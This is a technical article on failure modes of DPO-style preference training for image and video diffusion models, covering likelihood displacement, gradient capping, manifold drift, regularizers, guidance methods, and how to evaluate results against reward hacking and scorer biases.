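Because the DPO loss depends only on d_w − d_l, it can fall while the generator gets worse at both outputs. Suppose β = 500 and the loss multiplies this difference by −β/2. If the winner's error rises by 0.002 and the loser's by 0.006, then d_w − d_l = −0.004, the logit is −250 × (−0.004) = 1.0 and the loss is about 0.313. The loss would be the same if the winner's error had fallen by 0.004 and the loser's had not changed, so the loss curve can't show whether the generator has become worse at producing the preferred output.

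Language-model researchers call this likelihood displacement. The probabilities of winner and loser both fall, and the lost probability goes to outputs that appear in no pair. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss does not itself prevent this. They show that the same loss follows from a different problem, in which the KL penalty covers only the outputs that appear in the pairs. If some output outside the pairs has a reward at least as high, the optimum of that second problem leaves every output in the pairs, winners included, with at most 1/e (37%) of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet because nearly every possible image is outside the pairs. The proof covers only the optimum, and whether training reaches it depends on the network and the optimizer.

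SquaredPO addresses displacement by replacing the KL divergence with another measure, which in effect raises beta for an output as its probability drops. In a test on a language model, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

### Both errors rise in practice

Fu and colleagues tracked the two errors while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps. The margin widened throughout, as intended, but both errors rose. The images got worse, with oversaturated colors and odd textures.

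The two terms of the loss are unbalanced because the winner's error can only fall to some floor, while the loser's can rise without limit. The gradient of a squared error is also proportional to the error, so training tends to push harder on the loser as its error grows. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) attributes the instability of DPO-style training to this kind of imbalance.

Lowering the loser's probability also affects the winner, because both outputs go through the same weights with the same prompt and noise. The more alike the outputs are, the greater the harm to the winner. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* analyzes this for Flow-DPO on video and finds that the winner's probability can drop when the two clips are similar and the loser's gradient is larger. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several language-model studies that also attribute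 the problem to pairs with similar answers. This is a difficulty for video, where pairs with similar motion are one of the better ways to keep the generator from favoring still clips.

### Capping the loser's gradient

Fu and colleagues' remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, weakens the push on the loser just enough to protect the winner. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights, and multiply the loser's gradient by a factor λ. A small training step of size η then changes the winner's error by approximately

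−η · (‖g_w‖² − λ · g_w·g_l)

This is zero or negative as long as

λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l)

If the inner product g_w·g_l is zero or negative, raising the loser's error does not raise the winner's, so λ can stay at 1.

Suppose the model has only two weights, with g_w = (2, 0) and g_l = (3, 1). Then ‖g_w‖² is 4 and the inner product is 6. Ordinary DPO, with λ = 1, raises the winner's error by 2η and the loser's by 4η. At the cap, λ = 4/6, the winner's error does not change and the loser's rises by 0.67η, so the margin still widens.

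Calculating this exactly takes a separate gradient over all the weights for each image. Fu and colleagues instead use the gradients with respect to the network's output, the predicted noise, which take almost no extra computation. The inner product of these gradients differs from the exact one by a factor that depends on how the output changes with the weights. They don't calculate that factor during training, but allow for it by multiplying the cap by 1 − μ as a safety margin. The result is a rule of thumb without the exact version's guarantee. Even the exact version holds only for small steps and only for the pair in the current batch, and optimizers such as AdamW change the direction of the step.

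The approximation costs very little. On an A100, a training step took 184 seconds instead of 183, while the exact version took 314 and scored almost the same. The table shows automatic scores on one set of prompts:

| Training | PickScore, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | −0.05 | 22.90 | 0.90 |
| Winners only | 21.68 | 0.66 | 22.28 | 0.85 |
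| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.17 | 22.88 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the cap | 21.74 | 0.62 | 23.08 | 1.03 |

The large gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is less impressive because plain fine-tuning on the winners (second row) did about as well. That model used μ = 0.9, which removes at least nine tenths of the loser's gradient whenever the exact limit would be below 1. In the two-weight example, λ would drop to 0.067 and both errors would fall, the loser's faster than the winner's. In Fu and colleagues' curves, the loser's error also falls, but the margin still grows. Much of the improvement on this model may therefore come from imitating good images. The SDXL results are better evidence for the cap itself. Fine-tuning on the winners made SDXL worse, probably because many Pick-a-Pic images come from weaker generators, but the capped version still improved slightly on DPO.

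Ordinary DPO barely changed Ovis-U1, a model with 3.6 billion parameters that both generates and edits images. With the cap, its HPSv2 score rose from 0.2986 to 0.3082 and its score on the editing benchmark ImgEdit rose from 4.00 to 4.11. These are all automatic measures.

*PrefPI* (2026), which applies Diffusion-DPO to recorded episodes of behavior, uses a cruder cap that limits how much the losing output's error can contribute and penalizes any rise beyond the limit. Its developers report much more stable training, but they also clipped the gradients and averaged the weights over time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cap alone.

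### Manifold drift

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage geometrically. Only a tiny share of all possible pixel grids look like images. These can be pictured as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the much larger space of all grids, and a pretrained generator has learned to produce outputs on it. Preference training should only move those outputs along the surface toward the preferred regions, but in manifold drift they leave the surface.

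At the optimum in the DPO derivation, the model cannot generate outputs off the thin surface where the reference model's outputs lie, because an output with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. But the flow version of the loss works on predicted velocities. Its first term pulls the predictions toward the winner, which is on the surface. Its second term, the subtracted error on the loser, pushes them away from the loser without giving them a target, and most directions away from a point on a thin surface lead off it.

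The theorem covers only one gradient step and the output that the generator makes from one sample of noise. If the step moves that output partly at right angles to the surface, the output lands off the surface for every small enough step size. The proof assumes that the surface is smooth and that the output changes smoothly with the weights. The theorem applies to any loss, including the loss for fine-tuning on winners. It does not prove that Flow-DPO's updates move the output partly at right angles to the surface, and it does not give the distance that the output moves.

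The theorem is also difficult to apply to real generators. A flow with a smooth velocity network maps noise to outputs reversibly, so it gives every possible output some probability, and there is no surface to leave. "The surface" must instead mean the region where the pretrained model puts nearly all its probability. The idea still makes sense with this looser definition, but the theorem no longer covers it, so the case against subtracting the loser's error depends on experiments.

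Han and colleagues' remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term to the loss that grows with the winner's own error. The version they tested is

L = τ · log(1 + exp((d_w − d_l)/τ) + exp((1−t)² · ℓ_w/τ))

where ℓ_w is the trained model's error on the winner, without subtracting the reference's, and τ = t/β. Without the last term, this is Flow-DPO multiplied by τ. With it, a large margin cannot make the loss small while the winner's error remains large. The factor (1−t)² makes the protection strongest near the finished image.

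In their main toy experiment, the data lie on a curved surface in three dimensions. Two bumps are the preferred regions and the dip between them is the dispreferred one. They trained a small flow model on the surface, fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps with each method and generated 10,000 points. The score is the average of two shares, the points on the surface and the points that are both on the surface and in a preferred region:

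| Method | In a preferred region (%) | On the surface (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-DPO, β = 1 | 92.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow-DPO, β = 100 | 43.4 | 88.2 | 0.629 |
| Diffusion-SDPO, β = 100 | 42.2 | 91.3 | 0.644 |
| Winners only | 93.6 | 88.3 | 0.858 |
| Flow-DPO with fine-tuning on winners, β = 1 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 0.857 |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 0.899 |

Flow-DPO with a small beta put 92% of its points above or below the preferred bumps and none of them on the surface. A large beta kept the points on the surface but hardly moved them toward the bumps. ThermoDPO moved the points toward the bumps and kept them on the surface.

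However, adding Flow-DPO to fine-tuning on winners did no better than the fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning on winners for ten times as many steps scored 0.954, well above ThermoDPO. The toy problem favors imitation because the winners already cover everything the model should produce. It may also put Diffusion-SDPO at a disadvantage, because that method leaves the loser's gradient at full strength whenever the two output gradients point in opposing directions. Such opposition is probably common in three dimensions and less common with images that share the same noise.

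### Adding a loss on the winners

A simpler fix is to keep the DPO loss and add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winners. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reg-DPO* after plain DPO failed on Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator. They used real videos as winners and the generator's own videos as losers. With plain DPO, the loss dropped abruptly, the errors on both winners and losers rose sharply, and the generated videos degraded into a grid-like blur.

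Real and generated videos are easy to tell apart, which may be why the loss dropped so fast. After that, the gradient was close to zero, so the loss did almost nothing to correct the generator.

Reg-DPO's loss is

L = −log σ(m) + r · ‖v − v_θ‖²

where the second term is the velocity error on the winner. Du and colleagues tried nine settings of r. The generator stopped deteriorating once r was about as large as β · σ(−m), the weight that DPO itself gives the pair, so they made that the default and let r change with it during training. The winner's gradient then has twice the weight of the loser's. The direction is the same as with a fixed λ of 0.5 in Fu and colleagues' scheme, though λ has to be smaller than that for some pairs.

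People compared the results on 495 test cases of human activity. Each cell counts the cases in which they preferred Reg-DPO, saw no difference or preferred the alternative:

| Reg-DPO against | Video quality | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 308 / 76 / 111 | 277 / 101 / 117 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 258 / 95 / 142 | 186 / 222 / 87 |
| Plain DPO | 262 / 104 / 129 | 193 / 189 / 113 |

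Reg-DPO also won all three comparisons on a broader set of videos, by smaller margins. Fine-tuning on the preferred videos alone made the clips more static, lowering dynamic degree from 52.1 to 46.9. Plain DPO raised it to 56.8 and Reg-DPO to 54.3, so the extra term reduced the gain in motion.

The winners here were real videos, better than anything the generator made. An extra loss on winners is riskier if they are worse than the generator's normal output, as when SDXL is trained on Pick-a-Pic or when the winners are images made in only 10 denoising steps. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* has a milder penalty for such cases, which applies only when the trained model does worse than the reference model on the winner. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds two losses on the winners to Diffusion-DPO,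 a denoising loss and a perceptual loss.

### Applying the preference at sampling time

Another way to avoid the damage is to train only lightly, or without subtracting the loser's error at all, and apply the preference while generating. This builds on classifier-free guidance, which most image and video generators already use. At each step, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

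v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

If the network predicts a velocity of −1.2 for a pixel with the prompt and −1.0 without it, a guidance weight of w = 4.5 gives −1.0 + 4.5 × (−0.2) = −1.9. Higher weights usually make the image match the prompt better, up to a point.

DPO changes the generator's predictions both with and without the prompt. Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion-NPO* that the prediction without the prompt should instead get worse, since the sampler moves away from it. They train a second copy of the generator on the same pairs with winner and loser swapped, and use it for that prediction. The two copies must stay similar, because if their errors were unrelated, a guidance weight of 7.5 would multiply the variance by almost 100. They therefore add some of the weight changes from ordinary preference training to the second copy.

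On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO, this raised PickScore from 20.98 to 21.58 and ImageReward from 0.11 to 0.31. The gain on SDXL was smaller, from 22.57 to 22.69 on PickScore. The video experiments used it with VADER instead of DPO and scored the clips with image reward models, so those results give little evidence about motion.

Jiang and colleagues use the same formula with two different models. Their method, PGD, starts from the original generator's prediction and adds w times the difference between the DPO model's prediction and the original's. Setting w to 0 gives the original generator, 1 gives the DPO model, and higher values amplify the change from DPO training. The DPO model therefore needs only light training, which can stop before the model starts to degrade.

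A second version, cPGD, doesn't use the DPO loss. It fine-tunes one copy on the winners and another on the losers, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and adds the difference between their predictions to the original generator's. No loser's error can run away during training, because both copies are learning to imitate images. The table shows how often automatic scorers preferred each method to the original generator, averaged over six scorers and two sets of prompts:

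| Method | SD 1.5 (%) | SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| PGD | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| cPGD | 68.8 | 70.8 |

PGD also improved a generator already trained with DPO, raising SDXL's rate from 65.2% to 74.8%. Scores rose up to a guidance weight of about 6, but then fell as the images became less natural and eventually chaotic. The models with the least training degraded least at high weights.

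PGD doubles the sampling time, which matters far more for video than for images. The slowdown need not be permanent, since Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce cPGD's combined predictions, and it still beat the other methods they compared it with. Until such a model is trained, the weight is easy to change, whereas changing beta requires a new training run.

### What the repairs cost in preference gain

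Han and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because all the methods used the same pairs. They took 1,000 prompts, generated 64 images for each with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and paired the best with the worst according to a program that reads the text in the image. Text accuracy is therefore the preference that training was meant to instill, and the other two columns show what happened to everything else. The guidance weight was 4.5:

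| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| Flow-DPO with a loss on winners | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 |
| Flow-DPO with a penalty for leaving the reference | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

Flow-DPO does poorly here even on text, but lowering the guidance weight to 2 raised its text accuracy to 0.93, the highest of any model. The original generator's accuracy fell to 0.36 at that weight. Preference training seems to have some of the same effect as guidance, so keeping the old weight makes the combined effect too strong. If a generator gets worse after DPO, it makes sense to try a lower guidance weight before concluding that the training is at fault. That would not have been enough for Flow-DPO, whose HPSv3 score was still only 7.18 at the lower weight.

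Measured against that 0.93, ThermoDPO kept about 82% of the gain in text accuracy. The loss on winners kept 85%, the penalty for leaving the reference kept 97%, and fine-tuning on winners alone kept 44%. ThermoDPO, however, had much better HPSv3 scores than the two other repairs. On a second generator, FLUX.2-klein, it kept just over 60% of Flow-DPO's gain in text accuracy and raised HPSv3 from 9.07 to 9.54, while Flow-DPO lowered it to 7.88. The reported models were trained for between 252 and 711 GPU-hours, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The human check covered 30 prompts, and one of the paper's authors was the only judge.

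Adding a loss on winners can do much more harm than this. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), a language model trained with plain DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment, and adding a loss on winners cut those scores to 4.25 and 8.45. By contrast, people who viewed Reg-DPO's outputs saw only improvements. The quality of the winners probably explains part of the difference.

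Published preference scores do not fall on average with the cap or with guidance, but neither method has been through a test like the one above, where the target and the side effects are separate. Reg-DPO's extra term is the easiest fix to try when the winners are clearly better than the generator's usual output, but the cap is safer when the winners vary in quality.

### What to plot and when to stop

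The most important plot shows d_w and d_l as separate curves. Most training programs already compute both but log only the loss. Du and colleagues also record the gradient weight, which shows when the generator has stopped learning from the pairs.

Errors from single training batches are too noisy to show whether the preferred outputs are getting worse. It is better to set aside a few hundred pairs, fix the noise samples and a few noise levels such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and measure the denoising errors on those pairs at every checkpoint. Plotting each noise level separately helps, since layout can deteriorate at high noise while the average error looks fine. Each checkpoint should also generate a dozen images or clips from fixed prompts and fixed starting noise.

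Here is an invented log, again with β = 500. The losses come from the average errors:

| Step | d_w | d_l | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.35 | 0.533 |
| 600 | −0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.65 | 0.420 |
| 900 | −0.0006 | 0.0030 | 0.90 | 0.341 |
| 1,200 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 | 1.00 | 0.313 |

The loss is lowest at step 1,200, but the error on the winners is lowest at step 600. By step 1,200, that error is higher than it was before training. *ACPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, reports a similar pattern under DPO. The winner's implicit reward rose early and then declined, while the loser's fell to about −25. The winner's reward was still about +2 at that point, so the decline begins well before the model does worse on the winner than the reference model does.

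A small rise in the winner's error can be harmless. In the three-output example, output B lost a little probability at the optimum even though it beats A. Training should stop when the winner's error keeps rising over several checkpoints while the loser's rises faster, especially once d_w is above zero or the fixed samples show harsh colors, grid textures or frozen motion. The run should then go back to the checkpoint where d_w was lowest. Restarting with the same settings would probably end the same way, so the new run needs a lower learning rate or one of the repairs.

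With Diffusion-SDPO, the same curves can be used to choose the safety margin, μ. Fu and colleagues advise raising μ if the winner's error drifts upward or oscillates, and lowering it in small steps if the winner's error is stable but the gap between the two errors has stopped growing. If both errors fall and the gap widens, μ can stay as it is. Although the objective is meant to raise the loser's error, the generator is improving on both outputs, and faster on the preferred one.

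## Checking whether the outputs improved

Denoising errors show how well the generator still fits its training pairs, but not whether people would prefer its new outputs. The easiest check is to score new outputs with the reward model that labeled the pairs. A higher score is only weak evidence that the outputs improved, because training on those labels pushes the generator toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it overrates.

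*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as rising reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. DPO on stored pairs doesn't query the reward model during training, so the generator can't keep searching for new outputs that the reward model overrates. The generator can still learn any labeling mistake that recurs across the pairs. According to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), standard image reward models often put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp details and compositions centered on people. If the winners regularly have higher contrast than the losers, the generator will learn to produce high contrast, and the same reward model will score that change as an improvement.

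### How picking the extremes picks errors

Choosing the best and worst of many samples also selects for scoring errors. The simple model used earlier to estimate wrong labels treats a score as true quality plus a random error. If the reward model ranks 73.59% of random pairs correctly, quality accounts for about 46% of the variance in scores and error for the other 54%. On average, the score gap between winner and loser splits in the same proportions (all in standard deviations of the score):

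| Candidates per prompt | Expected score gap | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.61 | 1.92 |

Using more candidates results in fewer wrong labels, but it also increases the absolute amount of the winner's lead that comes from reward model error. This matters when many of the errors share a cause, such as a bias toward high contrast.

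Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, ran a useful test of this on inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of an image. They generated 16 candidates per prompt, had each of nine scorers pick the best and worst, and ran DPO with identical settings each time. They then evaluated every trained model with all nine scorers and with GPT-4, which rated aesthetics, structure and agreement with the prompt. These are some of the results for the generator BrushNet:

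| Source of the labels | HPSv2 | PickScore | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.51 | 22.13 | 79.39 |
| Random pairs | 27.50 | 22.13 | 79.18 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 79.91 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 82.73 |
| Average rank from all nine scorers | 27.80 | 22.23 | 82.17 |

A developer who compared the BrushNet models only on HPSv2 would choose the one trained on HPSv2 labels, even though GPT-4 rated the one trained on PickScore labels highest. Shen and colleagues found that HPSv2 favors bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore tends to favor the opposite. BrushNet's images were already vivid, so HPSv2 labels pushed the model further in a direction it didn't need. On FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer, HPSv2 labels gave the better GPT-4 score, 84.70 against 84.19 for PickScore labels. That difference is small, since training on random pairs alone moved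 the score by 0.4. GPT-4 is also an automatic judge with its own biases, but it didn't label any of the pairs.

### What VideoDPO's total score hides

In *VideoDPO*, Liu and colleagues raised VideoCrafter2's VBench total from 80.44 to 81.93. The separate measures give a more mixed picture:

| VBench measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple objects | 40.66 | 52.29 |
| Spatial relationships | 35.86 | 48.71 |
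| Aesthetic quality | 63.13 | 63.18 |
| Subject consistency | 96.85 | 95.69 |
| Motion smoothness | 97.73 | 92.18 |
| Dynamic degree | 42.50 | 32.64 |

The total score is a weighted average, with four fifths of the weight on visual quality and one fifth on agreement with the prompt. Agreement with the prompt rose by 3.96 points and visual quality by 0.87, so they added 0.79 and 0.70 points to the total. A generator can therefore get a higher total if its videos have the right objects in the right places but less motion.

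The drop in motion smoothness is probably an artifact of the table. VBench rescales some raw measurements before combining them, and the figures for the trained model seem to be rescaled while those for the original model are not. A table in the paper's supplement gives the trained model the same subject consistency of 95.69, along with an overall consistency of 78.43. The overall consistency figure must be rescaled, because VBench converts a raw value of 36.4 to 100. Rescaling the original model's smoothness of 97.73 gives (97.73 − 70.6) / (99.75 − 70.6), or 93.07%. Smoothness then fell by about 0.9 points instead of 5.55, which makes it easier to see how the visual quality score could rise.

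Dynamic degree, the share of clips that count as moving, needs no rescaling, so its drop is better evidence of lost motion. A score of 32.64% would be 47 clips out of 144. If that was the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 40%, so the loss is probably real but could be small. With the same method, however, dynamic degree rose from 27.78% to 29.86% on T2V-Turbo and from 31.25% to 38.89% on CogVideo.

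CogVideo's VBench total rose from 79.30 to 79.80, but eight of the eleven measures that Liu and colleagues list fell, including aesthetic quality, from 61.25 to 58.64.

The VBench gains also come from a test that overlaps with the training signal. OmniScore uses VBench's own component models, so VBench would also score the winner higher in most pairs. VBench used new prompts, so the gains do show that the generator learned something general, but they can't show whether it also learned VBench's mistakes. The small human study described earlier, in which people chose *VideoDPO*'s clips most often, is better evidence.

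### Reward hacking after DPO

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, labeled pairs with one scorer at a time and checked the result with two others. They generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts with SDXL and trained on the best and worst. The scorers were MPS for general preference, VQAscore for agreement with the prompt, and VILA for aesthetics without regard to the prompt. The table shows how often each preferred the DPO model's image to the original's:

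| Scorer that made the labels | MPS (%) | VQAscore (%) | VILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| VQAscore | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| VILA | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 |

The generator trained on VILA's labels had a win rate of 81.8%, but its outputs matched the prompt slightly less well. Training on VQAscore's labels hardly raised the win rate as measured by VQAscore itself, so using a scorer to label a whole dataset doesn't necessarily improve the generator on what that scorer measures.

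These judges are all automatic, but human ratings from the Curriculum DPO experiments confirm the problem. People liked ordinary DPO's images less even as the aesthetic predictor's score rose.

There is less evidence on variety. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked how much a model's images for the same prompt differed during training. Standard DPO kept less variety than a version with an added penalty, and the gap widened as training went on. The comparison is between two training methods, and the one that kept more variety was the paper's own.

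Training on few prompts for a long time makes reward hacking more likely. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) uses a reward model to rank images, and warns that its method can lead to reward hacking when developers train on very simple prompts for too many iterations.

### Reward hacking after policy-gradient training

The most detailed studies of reward hacking in image generators use policy gradients. The size of the effects they found may not carry over to DPO, because the generator in these studies keeps producing new outputs for the scorer to rate. The direction of the effects is still relevant, since many developers use the same scorers to label DPO pairs.

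Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, trained FLUX.1-dev for 300 steps with HPSv2.1 as the only reward. They then generated images for 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, art styles, layouts and lighting, and measured how varied the results were:

| Measure | FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
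|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Spread of color, contrast and brightness | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Training with Flow-GRPO raised the reward but made nearly everything else worse. The generator covered only a quarter as much of the range of art styles as before, even though the prompts named the styles. Adding CLIP score as a second reward raised style coverage, but only to 0.133.

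Twenty evaluators saw the difference when they compared images from five models and chose the model that best reflected the requested variety. For lighting and color, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues' own method did best in this study, but the comparison between FLUX and the two standard methods doesn't depend on that result.

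In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. Training on HPS produced oversaturated, unrealistic colors. Rewards for showing the right objects led to plain scenes with one central object. With every reward, the images often had structural faults such as duplicated limbs or bent tennis rackets.

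To find out why the rewards didn't prevent faults such as extra limbs, the researchers collected 202 pairs in which people had marked one image as having such a fault and the other as clean. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, about the same as chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half, and the aesthetic predictor in 42%. A scorer that can't detect these faults can't penalize them, whether its scores are used as rewards or to label preference pairs.

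The effect of training also depends on the model's size. With GPT-4o as the judge, HPS training raised the realism rating of the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.355 to 0.452. On the seven-billion-parameter version, it lowered the realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475 while raising the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653. The smaller model had many real faults that training on a crude reward could fix, and the larger one seems to have had fewer.

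### A procedure for testing the trained generator

1. Set aside a few hundred prompts before training, with no near-copies in the training set. Include requests that go against the scorer's likely tastes, such as dim lighting, black and white, a flat drawing or an ordinary face.
2. Generate outputs from the original and the trained model with the same starting noise, sampler and number of steps. Tune the guidance weight for each on other prompts.
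3. Score both sets with the reward model that made the labels and with at least one that didn't.
4. Report each quality separately: agreement with the prompt, visual quality, consistency and, for video, the amount of motion.
5. Generate eight or more outputs for some of the prompts and measure how much they differ.
6. Show people the paired outputs in random order, without saying which model made which, and allow ties.

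Starting the original and trained models from the same noise often gives outputs with similar layouts, which makes it easier to see what training changed. Chance still affects the comparison, and using one seed per prompt can't show how varied a model's outputs are for that prompt.

The second scorer should be built differently from the first. HPS and the aesthetic predictor both build on CLIP, and in Hong and colleagues' runs, training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score while agreement with the prompt fell. An object detector, or a vision-language model that answers specific questions about the image, is more likely to make different mistakes. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), a generator trained on GenEval also improved on CLIP score, which suggests that it followed prompts better, but its PickScore slipped late in training. The paper attributes the drop to the fact that GenEval gives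 higher scores to simple, unambiguous images.

LPIPS, a common measure of variety, calculates the distance between two images using features from a neural network. Eight images for one prompt make 28 pairs, and the average distance over the pairs is the diversity score. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) reports this average within each prompt and also across all samples. The two averages reveal different failures. The distance within a prompt falls if every image of a dog has the same pose, while the distance across prompts should fall if dogs, boats and kitchens all take on the same glossy look.

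A lower average distance between images isn't always bad, because broken images also differ from each other. If two of the original model's eight images were garbled and the trained model fixed them, the average distance would probably drop. So it helps to look at the images, or to calculate the distance only over outputs that people find acceptable. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) also separates lost variety from what it calls semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognizable, and a model can have either problem without the other.

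The choice of reward affects how easily a developer will notice damage. Han and colleagues point out that damage from a text-reading reward is easy to see. PickScore judges the whole image, so a model can drift from the original generator's output while its images still look good. This makes a quick look at a few samples a less reliable check when the reward is PickScore.

### How much a win rate can show

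Suppose people prefer the trained model in 58% of 200 comparisons. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.58 and n = 200, the square root is 0.035 and the margin is 0.068, so the interval runs from about 51% to 65%. The trained model is probably better, but the result fits both a negligible improvement and a substantial one. The interval shrinks slowly as the number of comparisons grows:

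| Comparisons | 95% interval around 58% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 48% to 68% |
| 200 | 51% to 65% |
| 400 | 53% to 63% |
| 1,000 | 55% to 61% |

A true win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons to detect four times out of five.

The formula assumes the comparisons are independent. Ten people who each judge the same 20 pairs also give 200 answers, but they will often agree because they see the same clips. If the correlation between two people's answers to the same pair is 0.3, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 54 independent ones. The interval around 58% then widens to between 45% and 71%. Showing 200 different pairs once each is better than showing 20 pairs ten times.

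*VideoDPO*'s human study used ten people and 20 prompts, and its clips received 46% of the choices. If everyone judged every prompt and the correlation was again 0.3, the interval around that figure would be roughly 33% to 59%. Even after this correction, the whole interval is above the 25% expected by chance with four models to choose from.

The way ties are counted can change the win rate a great deal. In the blind test of Diffusion-APO's half-online stage, the new model won 86 times, tied 148 times and lost 22 times. Leaving out the ties gives a win rate of 80%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 62.5%. Both are correct, but the second gives a better idea of how often a viewer would notice any improvement, and reporting all three counts avoids having to choose between them.

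Choosing the best of many checkpoints and reporting its win rate on the same prompts inflates the result. If ten checkpoints are all as good as the original model and people compare each one with the original 200 times, the highest win rate will be about 55% on average. The final comparison therefore needs prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

### Whose preferences the labels represent

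A win rate also depends on who judges. In the ViPO data, individual people agreed with the majority on only 74.9% of image pairs, so even a label that perfectly matches the majority will often be wrong for a particular viewer. Hard labels exaggerate the majority's preference. If 60% of viewers prefer vivid colors, the vivid image may be labeled the winner every time, whereas training on a soft label of 0.6 with β = 1 would only raise its likelihood relative to the muted image to 1.5 times what it was before training.

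Some biases are common to most raters. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and then rate how attractive each face was. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Participants tended to give the real faces higher ranks when they found them more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

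In a leaderboard simulated from these rankings, attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. A generator could therefore do well in a human comparison by making people prettier, and blind testing would not reveal this.

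Reward models learn the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes of 100 faces, one at a time, and measured how each edit changed the scores. For four of five preference models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, possibly because its annotators' instructions stressed agreement with the text, fidelity and harmlessness over personal taste. Generators aligned with such preferences produced younger and more feminine faces, sometimes even when the prompt asked for an unattractive face.

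*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the bias extends to race. It compared scores for images that differed mainly in race or gender presentation, and HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest. When the researchers optimized images directly for these scores, varied subjects became White. DPO optimizes for the scores far less aggressively, so it may cause a smaller shift, but pairing the highest-scoring image with the lowest-scoring one would push in the same direction.

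A reward model's style preferences can also make it misjudge whether an image follows the prompt. *Position* (2025) had reward models choose between images for prompts that asked for an unconventional look. Most did worse than the CLIP and BLIP models they were built from, and HPSv3 sometimes did worse than guessing. The original CLIP and BLIP could identify the better match, so the preference training seems to have caused the failure.

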